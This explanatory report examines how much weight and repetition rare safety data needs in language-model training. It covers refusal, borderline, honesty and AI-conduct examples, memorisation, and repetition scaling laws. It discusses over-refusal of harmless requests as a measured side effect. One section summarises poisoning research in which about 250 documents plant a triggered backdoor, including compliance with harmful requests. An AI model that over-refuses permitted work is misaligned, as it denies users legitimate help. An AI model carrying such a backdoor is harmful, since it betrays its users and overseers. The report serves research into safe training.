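# How heavily to upweight rare safety data when training a language model

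## Mixture weights, repetition and the data at issue

A language model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in its training data from the ones before it, adjusting its numerical parameters after every batch to improve its predictions. It picks up patterns that appear constantly but can easily miss rare ones, and much of what developers want to teach for safety is rare. Ordinary web text contains few conversations in which an assistant refuses a request for malware and explains why, and few in which someone asked a factual question admits to not knowing the answer.

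Developers respond by upweighting the rare examples, which means giving them more influence than their natural share. They can draw the existing examples more often (upsampling), write new ones, or multiply the training loss of chosen examples so that each has a larger effect (loss weighting). More training on refusals leaves less time for other training, and a model that sees a small set of examples repeatedly can memorize their wording.

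That leaves two questions. The first is how much exposure a model needs before it learns a rare pattern at all. The second is at what point more weight stops helping, damages the model's general ability, or makes it refuse harmless requests.

### Three stages of training

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on general text that comes mostly from the web. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) cites a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens.

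Midtraining had no standard definition, so Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) gave a working one in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*. They define it as an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and usually longer than fine-tuning, that uses more specialised data with some general text still mixed in. If the general text is dropped altogether, the phase is called continued pretraining.

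Fine-tuning, which much of the literature calls post-training, is the final stage of training. The model trains on examples of wanted behaviour, usually laid out as conversations. This stage often has several steps. The model first imitates written answers, then may learn from pairs of better and worse answers, or from reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and midtrained them on 50 billion. They then fine-tuned the models on 2.15 million conversations, of which 150,000 (about 7%) were safety examples, and on 270,000 preference pairs, of which 26,000 (about 10%) concerned safety. These are shares of examples, not tokens. A two-sentence refusal is much shorter than a worked solution in mathematics, so safety examples could make up much less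 than 7% of the text in the conversations.

### The rare data

Five kinds of data matter here, and they look quite different on the page.

Documents about AI conduct show AI systems behaving in a particular way, in ordinary-looking prose. Tice and colleagues generated nearly 15 million of them, about 11 billion tokens, in the form of research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots. Each document shows an AI in a high-stakes situation choosing either the good or the bad action, and gives the AI's reasons for avoiding the alternative. Developers use such material in pretraining and increasingly in midtraining, which *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes as an active research direction. Anthropic trains its Claude models with documents that reflect Claude's constitution (a written account of how the model should behave), demonstrations of good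 answers, and reinforcement learning.

A refusal example pairs a harmful request with an answer that declines it. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split the typical answer into a stock statement, such as "I'm unable to assist with that request", and a rationale, which is the explanation of what is wrong with the request. Refusals are used mainly in fine-tuning, but also in pretraining. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built a pretraining dataset called *RefuseWeb* by having a model turn web pages that a classifier had rated as seriously harmful into dialogues. In each dialogue, a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines, explains why and, where it can, offers an alternative. They then had the dialogues rewritten as educational articles so that the same moral lesson would also appear outside a conversation. *When Should We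 Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) also adds request-and-refusal pairs directly to the pretraining corpus.

A borderline example is a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, paired with a helpful answer. Kim and Kim contrast blowing up a house with blowing up a balloon. Some borderline examples use a dangerous-looking word in an innocent setting, such as "morphine" in academic chemistry or "liquidate assets" in venture capital, both from *Safety for Whom?* (2026). The same work also includes harder pairs, whose two requests can't be told apart by vocabulary. These pairs keep the event or institution fixed and change only what the user wants, a factual explanation in one case and a piece of advocacy in the other.

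Honesty demonstrations show a model admitting something, most often ignorance. To build them, developers first have to find out what the model doesn't know. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) samples five answers to each question, scores the model by the fraction that are right, and adds a marker meaning "I don't know" to the training answer when all five are wrong. These examples are specific to the model tested, because a stronger model may know the answer, and training it on the same admission would teach it to deny knowledge it has. Other demonstrations concern the model's own conduct. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), the user asks whether the assistant's previous reply was honest, and the assistant answers truthfully.

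Rare-domain cases teach a model to behave well in settings that most of the safety data doesn't cover. Language is the clearest example. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), states that safety knowledge in English does not readily transfer to other languages, and *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) focuses on Arabic alone. The domain can also be a format. Meta added examples in which the model behaves safely after many unsafe exchanges earlier in the conversation. Or the domain can be a moral subject that ordinary safety data barely covers, such as compassion towards animals, which *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) presents either in stand-alone documents or in questions with compassionate answers.

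### Weight, unique tokens and repetition count

Call the scarce source the target data and the abundant source that fills the rest of the mixture the generic data. The mixture weight, *h*, is the fraction of all training tokens that come from the target data. The unique target tokens are the size of the target dataset with each example counted once. The repetition count, *r*, is how many times the model sees each unique example, on average, over the whole of training. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, tie the three together:

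*r* = *h* × total tokens / unique target tokens

The numerator is the number of target tokens the model reads. Dividing it by the number of unique target tokens gives the number of passes. If a developer trains on only one source, *h* is 1 and the formula reduces to total tokens divided by unique tokens. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) define the repetition rate this way in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*.

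The same mixture weight can produce very different amounts of repetition, depending on the length of the training stage. Suppose a developer gives a 50-million-token safety corpus 1% of the mixture. In a pretraining run of 5 trillion tokens, 1% is 50 billion tokens, so the model goes through the corpus 1,000 times. In a midtraining stage of 50 billion tokens, 1% is 500 million tokens, so the model goes through it 10 times.

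| Stage and total tokens | Mixture weight *h* | Target tokens read | Repetition count *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 5 trillion | 1% | 50 billion | 1,000 |
| Pretraining, 5 trillion | 0.01% | 500 million | 10 |
| Pretraining, 5 trillion | 0.001% | 50 million | 1 |
| Midtraining, 50 billion | 1% | 500 million | 10 |
| Midtraining, 50 billion | 0.1% | 50 million | 1 |

It is therefore hard to judge a mixture by its percentage alone. Sedova and colleagues make the same point about dataset size: the same weight can be safe or harmful, depending on how much unique data there is. For example, Tice and colleagues gave the documents they wrote a weight of about 1% in both pretraining and midtraining. Roughly half of their 11 billion tokens described well-behaved AI, and the two stages together used 5.5 billion, so the model would have seen each of those documents about once. With only 50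 million unique tokens, the same weight over the same amount of training would repeat each document about 110 times.

The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any kind of data. The effect of a given *r* on a model has to be measured, and Sedova and colleagues studied it on foreign-language text, mathematics, scientific papers and similar data, but not on refusals. The count also covers only exact repeats. If every refusal in a corpus opens with the same sentence, as in templated data, the model trains on that sentence far more than *r* times.

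Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Forking*, write that production pretraining rarely replays data, while Jha and colleagues call repetition standard practice. Both can be right, because repetition differs by source within one mixture. Jha and colleagues cite GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which went through its Wikipedia text 3.4 times but made less than one full pass through its general web crawl. Scarce safety data in pretraining would be repeated about as often as Wikipedia was, or much more. In fine-tuning, as Yu and colleagues note, developers often make several passes over the entire set. The ordinary instructions then repeat along with the refusals, so raising *h* by adding new refusals does not change *r*.

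### Memorisation and overfitting

Repeating training data causes memorisation and overfitting, which people often confuse. Memorisation means the model stores particular training examples and can reproduce them. Overfitting means it improves on the training examples while getting worse on unseen examples of the same kind.

*Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) gives separate tests for memorisation and overfitting, both of which a developer can run during training. Memorisation is measured as the fraction of positions in a stretch of training text where the model ranks the true next token first. Overfitting starts at the first pass over the data in which prediction error on held-out text rises instead of falling. A model can memorise a good deal before that point, so overfitting is a sufficient but not a necessary condition for memorisation, as *Memorization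 in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) puts it.

The first test can mistake generalisation for memorisation. For example, a model that has learned to add will give the right sum for two numbers it has never seen together. Morris and colleagues therefore subtract what general knowledge already explains. They measure how compactly a training example could be encoded using a reference model that captures general patterns in such text, then how much shorter the code becomes when the trained model is also available. They call this saving, in bits, unintended memorisation and count the rest as generalisation.

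The objection matters a lot for refusals. A model that refuses a new harmful request with a sentence copied word for word from its training set has still done what its developers wanted. Memorisation becomes a problem if the model recognises only the harmful requests it trained on and complies with a rephrased one, or if it gives the memorised refusal to harmless requests that look similar.

### Two kinds of damage, and what the measures miss

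Giving safety data too much weight can make a model worse at general tasks such as writing code, doing arithmetic or predicting web text. It can also leave those abilities intact but cause false refusals, so that a model able to explain how to inflate a balloon declines to do so. A measure that detects the loss of ability can miss the false refusals.

Validation loss is the average prediction error on held-out text, measured as the mean of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better. Perplexity, which many papers report instead, is the exponential of this average. Loss on held-out target data shows whether the model is still learning the rare pattern, while loss on held-out generic data shows what it is forgetting, which is how Liu and colleagues use it. Both score only one reference wording, so a perfectly good refusal in different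 words counts as an error. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (Ruan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuned models whose perplexity on test solutions rises while their final answers stay about as accurate as before.

Benchmark accuracy, the share of test questions a model gets right, errs in the opposite direction because it can miss weaknesses. The models that Ruan and colleagues describe look fine by this measure but cope less well with altered prompts and unfamiliar problems. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* points out that accuracy gives no credit for a correct "I don't know", so a lucky guess scores higher than an honest admission of ignorance. Accuracy can also miss false refusals almost entirely, because most benchmark questions don't sound dangerous. Maini and colleagues, for example, report no loss on standard benchmarks alongside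 a modest rise in false refusals.

Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, uses two rates to measure refusals. The violation rate is the share of harmful requests that the model wrongly fulfils, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly refuses. Neither rate is informative alone, because a model can get a violation rate of zero by refusing everything, or a false refusal rate of zero by answering everything. Both rates also depend on the test set, most of all on how closely the harmless requests resemble harmful ones. The report gives no false refusal rate for attacks that fill a long conversation with unsafe exchanges, because Meta had no borderline prompts for them.

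Researchers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a common method, filtering for rejection words. This takes little compute, but it counts a reply as compliance if the reply gives only warnings and avoids the usual phrases. Kim and Kim use a second language model as a judge to separate real help from partial refusals and overcautious answers.

The two rates don't apply to every kind of safety data. For honesty demonstrations, the nearest equivalent of a false refusal is an "I don't know" attached to a correct answer. For documents about AI conduct, Tice and colleagues give their models 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action, and count how often the model picks the misaligned one. This works even on a model without fine-tuning, but it measures a choice between two prewritten actions, which is different from what the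 model would do if it had to come up with its own.

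## The least exposure a model needs to learn a rare pattern

Good experiments support two different answers to whether learning a rare pattern depends on its share of the training data or on the number of examples the model sees, though nearly all of them used something other than safety data. The difference matters when a developer moves from a 100-billion-token training run to a 10-trillion-token one with the same safety documents, because their share of the data falls to a hundredth of what it was. If learning depends on share, the developer needs 100 times as much safety text or 100 times as much repetition, whereas the same corpus is enough if learning depends on the number of examples.

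### How many exposures a fact needs

In an early study, *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models only on invented biographies and measured how many bits of knowledge each model stored. They counted each appearance of a fact, in any wording, as one exposure, so one pass through a corpus that words a fact 40 ways gives 40 exposures. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures per fact, and about 1 bit after 100. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) also found that storage levels off at about 1,000 passes.

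Those figures describe models filled to capacity, and a model with spare capacity can need far fewer exposures. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted biographies into ordinary web text. With 16 copies of a biography in its 100 billion training tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model could supply a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy if the prompt contained the rest of the biography. It did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name.

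Even one exposure can measurably change a model's predictions. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compared documents that an OLMo 2 model had seen once with matched documents it had never seen. The model's predictions had improved more on the seen document in 85% of 4,832 pairs. The average gain was 0.022 nats per token, or roughly 2% more probability on each correct token.

The number of exposures a model needs also depends on the numeric format used in training. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) found that models pretrained in 4-bit formats need about 1.3 or 1.6 times as many exposures to learn a rare fact, depending on the format. Counts from older 16-bit experiments may therefore be too low for these models.

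Allen-Zhu and Li had already noticed a bigger problem with counting exposures, which is that learning also depends on the rest of the training data. When seven eighths of the training tokens came from biographies too numerous to learn, the model stored 20 times less information from the useful biographies after the same 100 exposures. Even after 1,000 exposures, it stored 1.3 times less than it did after 100 exposures without the unlearnable biographies. Putting a special token in front of every useful biography cut the 20-fold loss to twofold.

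### A threshold share for facts

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, studied the effect of surrounding text directly. They invented people with five random attributes (birth date, birth city, university, major and employer), described each person in varying sentences, and mixed the biographies into web text. They then gave each model the beginnings of sentences, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and counted how many it completed exactly.

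A 70-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 biographies in the mixture, learned almost nothing from the biographies until they had a large mixture weight. At a weight of 25%, its accuracy was 0.8%, compared with 0.4% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 7% at a weight of 30%, 40% at a weight of 40%, and 58% at a weight of 45%. For a 410-million-parameter model with 1.28 million biographies, accuracy stayed near zero at weights up to 30% and jumped to 80% at a weight of 40%.

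Gu and colleagues tested whether the low-weight models just needed more training. They trained the 70-million-parameter model 16 times as long at a weight of 20%, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy was still near zero. As they lowered the weight, the training needed to reach a given accuracy at first grew in proportion to 1/*h*, then faster than exponentially.

The 30% threshold comes from tiny models, and the 30% was split between biographies of 320,000 people, so each biography made up only about one in every million tokens. The threshold may therefore not apply to safety data, most of which makes up less than 30% of training data, including Tice and colleagues' documents at about 1%.

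### Competition for capacity

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold as a competition for limited space in the model. Suppose the loss on web text falls with capacity *M* as *A*·*M*^(−α), where *A* and α are constants. One more unit of capacity spent on web text then lowers the total loss by

(1 − *h*) × *A*α*M*^(−(α+1))

Let *p* be how often each fact comes up within the target data. The same unit spent on facts lowers the total loss by *h* × *p*. Ideal training puts each unit wherever it lowers the loss most. While *hp* is the smaller number, all of the capacity goes to web text and none to the facts, however many times they appear. For small weights this gives

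*h* threshold ∝ 1 / (*p* × *M*^(α+1))

The threshold frequency should therefore fall quickly as models grow, because devoting more capacity to web text helps a larger model less. To test this, Gu and colleagues mixed in 10,000 biographies that appeared at very different rates and looked for the rarest ones each model size had learned. The threshold frequency scaled as model size to the power −1.152, close to the predicted −1.283. At the measured rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

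Data from released models shows the same tradeoff between size and frequency, but no sharp threshold. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters for scholarly references on 24 topics. The quality of the references rose smoothly with the logarithms of model size and of the number of works published on the topic, and those two variables explained 60% of the variation. Each fact could still have a sharp threshold, since a topic contains many facts of different rarity and averaging over them would smooth the curve. The study is also observational, and the number of published works is only a proxy for what was in the models' training data.

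*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) accepts that there is a threshold but disputes that limited capacity explains it. In its theory, while a new pattern is still weak, competing patterns erode it faster than training builds it. If the new pattern makes up less than a critical share of the training data, it would not form within any realistic number of tokens, however much spare capacity the model has. The theory is about how attention patterns form, so it may apply better to skills than to facts. For the biographies, limited capacity seems the better explanation because it correctly predicts the effect of removing some of the facts.

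### Learning more by dropping some facts

If a dataset contains *S* equally common facts, *p* is proportional to 1/*S*, so removing some facts lowers the threshold for the rest. Gu and colleagues tested this by removing facts from the 410-million-parameter model's training data while keeping the mixture weight at 20% and the training length at 32 billion tokens. The exposures below follow from their figure of about 100 passes over 320,000 biographies at a 10% weight.

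| Biographies kept | Approximate exposures each | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280,000 (all) | 50 | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 80 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 90 | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 100 | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 200 | 23.5% |

The scores seem to be out of the full 1.28 million biographies, which would explain why keeping a quarter of them gives just under 25%. Dropping almost half of the biographies raised the score from almost zero to about 40%. Raising the weight of the full set to 30% instead lowered accuracy on general benchmarks by two points, and the model still learned none of the biographies.

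The table is also strong evidence that the number of exposures alone doesn't determine whether a model learns a rare pattern. About 90 exposures each were enough with 720,000 biographies, but the same model at the same weight learned nothing with all 1.28 million, even after Gu and colleagues extended training to about 200 exposures each.

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) similarly concludes from theory that, with a limited training budget, leaving rare situations out entirely is better than giving them a small share. This maximises average performance over the situations a model will meet in use, but it would be a poor guide for safety, where a rare request can do harm far out of proportion to its frequency.

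### A near-constant count for a single behaviour

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. At every size, 250 documents were enough to plant the behaviour, and 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's.

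Halving or doubling the clean text for the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models did not change the pattern. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which is closer to safety training. The planted behaviour there was to comply with harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse, and raising the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) later supported the finding, with a qualification, by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B to answer in German when the user had a particular name. With 1,500 such examples, the behaviour appeared in every run, with up to 400,000 clean examples added. With 500, adding clean data weakened the behaviour, and with 400 among 100,000 clean examples, it disappeared. The minimum of about 500 applies to a batch size of 128 and seems to change with batch size. A rule based on the number of examples alone may therefore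 work only well above this minimum.

### How both results can be true

Model size explains part of the conflict. Souly and colleagues' largest model had about 22 times as many parameters as their smallest, and the same documents made up a share of its training data about 22 times smaller. Gu and colleagues' measured exponent implies that the threshold share needed to learn a fact would fall about 35-fold over that range. Even if only the share mattered, a fixed number of documents would therefore exceed the threshold more easily in the larger model.

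That can't explain the tests at a fixed model size, where more clean text also made little difference. The likely reason is that the documents in a backdoor experiment all teach the same thing, whereas the 320,000 biographies contain 1.6 million separate facts, and knowing one person's employer doesn't help the model learn anyone else's. In the capacity formula, a single behaviour is the case *S* = 1, where every example counts towards one item that needs little capacity.

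The numbers fit this reading. The 70-million-parameter model began learning when each biography made up about one token in a million of its training data. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents still made up 1.6 tokens in a million for their largest model, whose threshold should be far lower. Their 100 documents failed even in the smallest model, where they made up about 14 tokens in a million, so those runs probably had too few examples rather than too small a share. A minimum share for a single behaviour could therefore exist below anything they tested. A pattern may need both a large enough share to be worth storing and enough examples to be learned, with each group of experiments limited by only one of these. This is an inference from comparing the two works, and no experiment has tested it.

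Experiments on other consistent rules point the same way:

- Gu and colleagues taught a 70-million-parameter model to find the largest of 30 numbers. It reached 60% accuracy after fewer than 3,500 distinct examples, which made up less than 0.01% of the mixture. The task still had a threshold, but thousands of times below the one for the full set of biographies.
- *Nothing from Something* (2026) taught arithmetic with zero to a small model that had never seen the number. Accuracy passed 60% with 64 examples and 90% with 1,024.
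- Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, taught a 163-million-parameter model to say which of two countries is larger. It learned the comparison when the task made up 0.1% of 1.1 billion tokens, but not at 0.01%. At the lower weight it settled into a shortcut based on which country the question named first or last.

Chan and colleagues' result is at least as compatible with a minimum count as with the critical density they propose, because they kept the total amount of training data fixed, so share and count rose together. Their training failed with about 110,000 tokens of the rare pattern and succeeded with about 1.1 million. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which falls between the two, but the tasks are too different for this comparison to prove much.

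A text's share of the training data clearly affects how well a model memorises it. Wei and colleagues inserted the same passages, biographies and test questions into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and the model trained on the larger corpus memorised them less well on nearly every measure. Forgetting is probably part of the reason. By the end of training, the model had forgotten text that appeared only in the first quarter, and it remembered text confined to the last quarter better than text spread throughout. Behaviours can fade too. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor. A model that sees enough examples to learn a pattern early in pretraining may therefore not retain it.

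### Refusals, honesty habits and rare facts

None of these experiments measures how many ordinary safety examples a model needs as the rest of its training data grows, so applying their results to safety data is an inference.

Refusal is closest to a single behaviour, since many different requests lead to the same kind of answer and every example reinforces it. Reports that a few hundred safety examples suffice in fine-tuning fit this, as would a small midtraining corpus that changed a model's conduct. But a backdoor is unusually easy to learn because its trigger is distinctive and nothing in the clean data contradicts it. Harmful requests, by contrast, resemble the harmless ones that get helpful answers throughout the generic data. The number of refusals needed to teach a model which requests to refuse could well grow with the amount of ordinary instruction data, even if the number needed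 to teach it how to refuse does not.

Similarly, a model could probably learn the honest habit of saying "I don't know" from a modest number of examples. Learning when to say it is harder, and looks more like the country comparison, where the model had to apply one rule to many separate pieces of knowledge. With too few examples, a model might learn a shortcut there too, such as denying knowledge of anyone with an unusual name.

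A rare-domain fact, such as which two uncommon medicines are dangerous together, resembles a line in one of the biographies, so its share of the training data should matter. If a thousand such facts have a tiny weight, the model might learn none of them. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, cite the threshold as a reason to repeat scarce data as token budgets grow. The developer could instead teach fewer facts more often, but would then have to choose which dangerous combinations the model will not know about.

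## How many repetitions a scarce dataset tolerates in a mixture

Repeating scarce data can make it a large enough share of training for a model to learn it, but each extra pass raises the risk of overfitting. Estimates of the best number of passes range from 3 to more than 30. They differ because researchers repeated different kinds of text, mixed in different amounts of fresh text, and meant different things by "best". All the researchers measured validation loss on text such as German web pages, mathematics or medical articles. None tested refusals or any other safety behaviour, so applying their estimates to safety data is an inference.

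### The four-pass rule

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to measure how much a repeated token is worth compared with a new one. In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on 44 billion unique tokens four times, and an identical model on 178 billion unique tokens once. The model trained on repeated data had only 0.5% higher validation loss. Results like this led to a popular rule that developers can repeat data about four times with almost no harm to performance.

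Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeated text stays nearly as good as fresh text for about four passes. Many developers treat four passes as a ceiling, but a developer with no more fresh text to add can still benefit from further repetition. The study found meaningful gains up to about 16 passes. With 100 million unique tokens, the lowest loss came at roughly 20 to 60 passes, in models far larger than so little text would normally justify.

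They also repeated the whole corpus in every run. A developer who upweights safety data in pretraining repeats only a small part of the mixture, and the model trains on most of the rest once.

### Up to 20 passes among fresh text

Sedova and colleagues studied this second situation in more than 2,000 training runs, with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. Their target data included German, French and Swahili web pages, mathematics, scientific papers and Wikipedia. They cut each source down, in some cases to 10 million tokens, and filled the rest of the mixture with generic web text that never repeated. For German, they tried 19 to 27 mixture weights for each combination of model and dataset size, and tracked German validation loss throughout training.

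When a small German dataset had a large weight, German loss fell at first and then rose sharply. The rise disappeared when the models had about 60 billion German tokens to draw on, so repetition was the cause. With that much German, a larger weight was always better.

The best repetition count grew with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. For the dataset of 50 million German tokens, that many repetitions required a weight of 9.5% in the smallest model and 1.9% in a 539-million-parameter model, which trained for about five times as long. In runs with two scarce sources, 20 million tokens of Wikipedia and 100 million of scientific papers, the best count was about 30. Developers don't need to hit these numbers exactly, because a wide range of counts, especially for small datasets, did at least as well as the best mixture trained with 10% less compute.

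Sedova and colleagues conclude that a mixture tolerates far more repetition than a single repeated corpus, and they compare their 15 to 20 passes with the older rule of four. This comparison is weaker than it looks because four is the number of passes that are nearly as good as fresh data, whereas 15 to 20 is the number that gives the lowest loss. Muennighoff and colleagues found that training without any generic text reached its lowest loss after at least as many passes. Experiments that vary the amount of fresh text give better evidence that mixing helps.

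### Why fresh text helps

Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, mostly from the web, with a small share from a specialised dataset of about 300 million tokens of chemistry, symbolic music or mathematical proofs. A weight of 5% repeated the specialised dataset about 33 times during pretraining, and for music this weight was among the best they tried. When they then fine-tuned the models on the specialised text alone, loss on held-out specialised text began to rise after about 5 passes.

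Their explanation is that generic text acts as a regulariser, meaning it discourages the model from fitting its training examples too closely. Specialised text makes up only a small part of each pretraining batch. Memorising a passage requires parameter changes that help with little else, and updates from fresh text probably keep disturbing them. A change that captures a general pattern, such as how chemists name compounds, is more likely to persist because it also helps with passages the model has not memorised.

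Pretraining and fine-tuning differ in more than their mixtures, so fresh text can't explain all of the gap between 5 and 33 passes. Mixing 10% or 20% generic text into the fine-tuning stage was a cleaner test. It slowed overfitting but helped less than including the specialised text in pretraining.

The pretraining runs also suggest that a dataset tolerates more repetition when it is more diluted in the mixture. With music at a weight of 10%, loss began to rise between 50 billion and 70 billion tokens, or 17 to 23 passes over the music. At 5%, the model could repeat the same music more times before a smaller weight became preferable. Sedova and colleagues, by contrast, report that the repetition count alone determined when overfitting began. Their finding may hold approximately over the weights they tried, with dilution making a smaller difference.

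With enough repetition, a model can overfit a very small dataset even when most of the mixture is fresh text. Baek and colleagues also took a model pretrained on 180 billion generic tokens and trained it on another 20 billion, with 1% drawn from a 3-million-token music dataset and the rest from generic text. The model went through the music about 67 times and overfitted badly. Many safety datasets are closer to 3 million tokens than to 300 million.

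### A scaling law for repeated data in a mixture

Sedova and colleagues turned their results into a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts the loss of others. It has three steps. The first converts repeated target data into an equivalent amount of fresh target data:

D_T = D_target × (1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁)))

D_target is the number of unique target tokens, *r* is the repetition count, and r₁ is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose value. At *r* = 1, D_T equals D_target. The next few passes each add almost as much as the first, later passes add progressively less, and D_T never exceeds D_target × (1 + r₁).

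This curve comes from Muennighoff and colleagues. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues fitted it to several sets of runs on a single repeated corpus and found r₁ values from about 7.5 to 23.8, depending on the data and training settings. The table applies three values of r₁ to a dataset of 50 million unique tokens, including 10, a round number chosen for illustration.

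| Repetition count *r* | Target tokens read | Worth in fresh tokens if r₁ = 7.75 | If r₁ = 10 | If r₁ = 23.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 million | 50 million | 50 million | 50 million |
| 4 | 200 million | 174 million | 180 million | 191 million |
| 10 | 500 million | 316 million | 347 million | 425 million |
| 20 | 1 billion | 404 million | 475 million | 704 million |
| 40 | 2 billion | 435 million | 540 million | 1.01 billion |

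Four passes are worth nearly the same at any of these values of r₁, consistent with the old rule, but the value matters much more at 20 passes. With r₁ = 10, the twentieth pass adds the equivalent of about 8 million fresh tokens, or 16% of what the first pass added.

The second step adds the generic data:

D_eff = (1 − *h*) × D_total + τ × D_T

D_total is the number of tokens in the whole run, so the first term counts the generic tokens. The constant τ is the value of a target token relative to a generic one for predicting target text. Suppose those 50 million German tokens have a weight of 10% in a run of 10 billion tokens, which means 20 passes over them. With r₁ = 10, D_eff is 9 billion plus 475 million × τ.

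The third step converts effective data into loss on the target text:

L = E + A / D_eff^α + γ*h*

E is the loss that no amount of data can remove, and A and α set how fast loss falls as effective data grows. The last term is a penalty for giving the target data a large weight, and it is fixed for a given *h*. For a run of a given length, raising *h* adds repeated target tokens of declining value, removes generic tokens and increases the penalty. The best weight balances these effects.

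### Where the law fails

To test the law, Sedova and colleagues fitted it to the first half of each training run and predicted the second half. It explained 95% of the variation in loss for German, 88% for mathematics, and 71% for quality-filtered web text. These percentages are weighted toward runs with heavy repetition. For German, the mixture weight calculated from the law was typically within a factor of 1.2 of the best one.

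Despite this good fit, the formula can't reproduce the overfitting curve that motivated it, in which loss fell and then rose during the actual runs. If *h* stays fixed as training continues, the generic term keeps growing and the target term grows or levels off, so D_eff keeps rising. The penalty γ*h* stays the same, so predicted loss keeps falling. A developer can still use the formula to choose a sensible weight for a given run length, because displaced generic text and the penalty on *h* both count against heavy repetition. But using the same weight in a run ten times longer means ten times as many repetitions of the safety data, and the formula will predict only lower loss.

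A second problem with the generic term is that it never levels off. It implies that enough English web text would bring German loss down to E + γ*h* however little German the model had seen. The experiments don't support this either, since models with small German datasets reached a plateau while models with unlimited German kept improving.

### A penalty that grows with every pass

Lovelace and colleagues allow loss to rise by counting repeated tokens in full and adding a separate penalty for overfitting. With *N* for the number of parameters and *U* for the number of unique tokens, their most detailed version is

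L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × r)^β + P × (r − 1)^δ × (N/U^g)^κ

The third term falls with each pass, as it would with fresh data. The last term is zero on the first pass, then grows with repetition and with the size of the model relative to the dataset. The constants were fitted to models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters that made up to 16 passes through web text. The fitted exponent δ is 1.675, so each pass adds more to the last term than the one before.

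Their published constants show where the two effects cross. For a 250-million-parameter model with 200 million unique tokens, they give the following losses, in nats per token:

| Repetition count *r* | Loss from limited data | Overfitting penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.90 |

The best number of passes over the scarce dataset is about 8. The model performs worse after 16 passes than after 4, whereas the saturating curve in the first step of the mixture law would still predict a small gain.

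The penalty also fits much better, explaining 99% of the variation among runs with repeated data, compared with 58% for the saturating curve. The gap was narrower, 96% to 84%, on the runs published by Muennighoff and colleagues, which went up to 64 passes. The size of the penalty also depends on training settings. A tenfold increase in weight decay, which keeps shrinking a model's parameters towards zero, cut the penalty by about 70%.

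Lovelace and colleagues repeated the whole corpus, so their constants don't describe a mixture. But two later experiments suggest that mixtures also need a penalty. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) mixed repeated natural text with rewritten text that never repeated. Removing the penalty made prediction errors 1.8 to 3.4 times larger, and the saturating curve was no more accurate than using no penalty.

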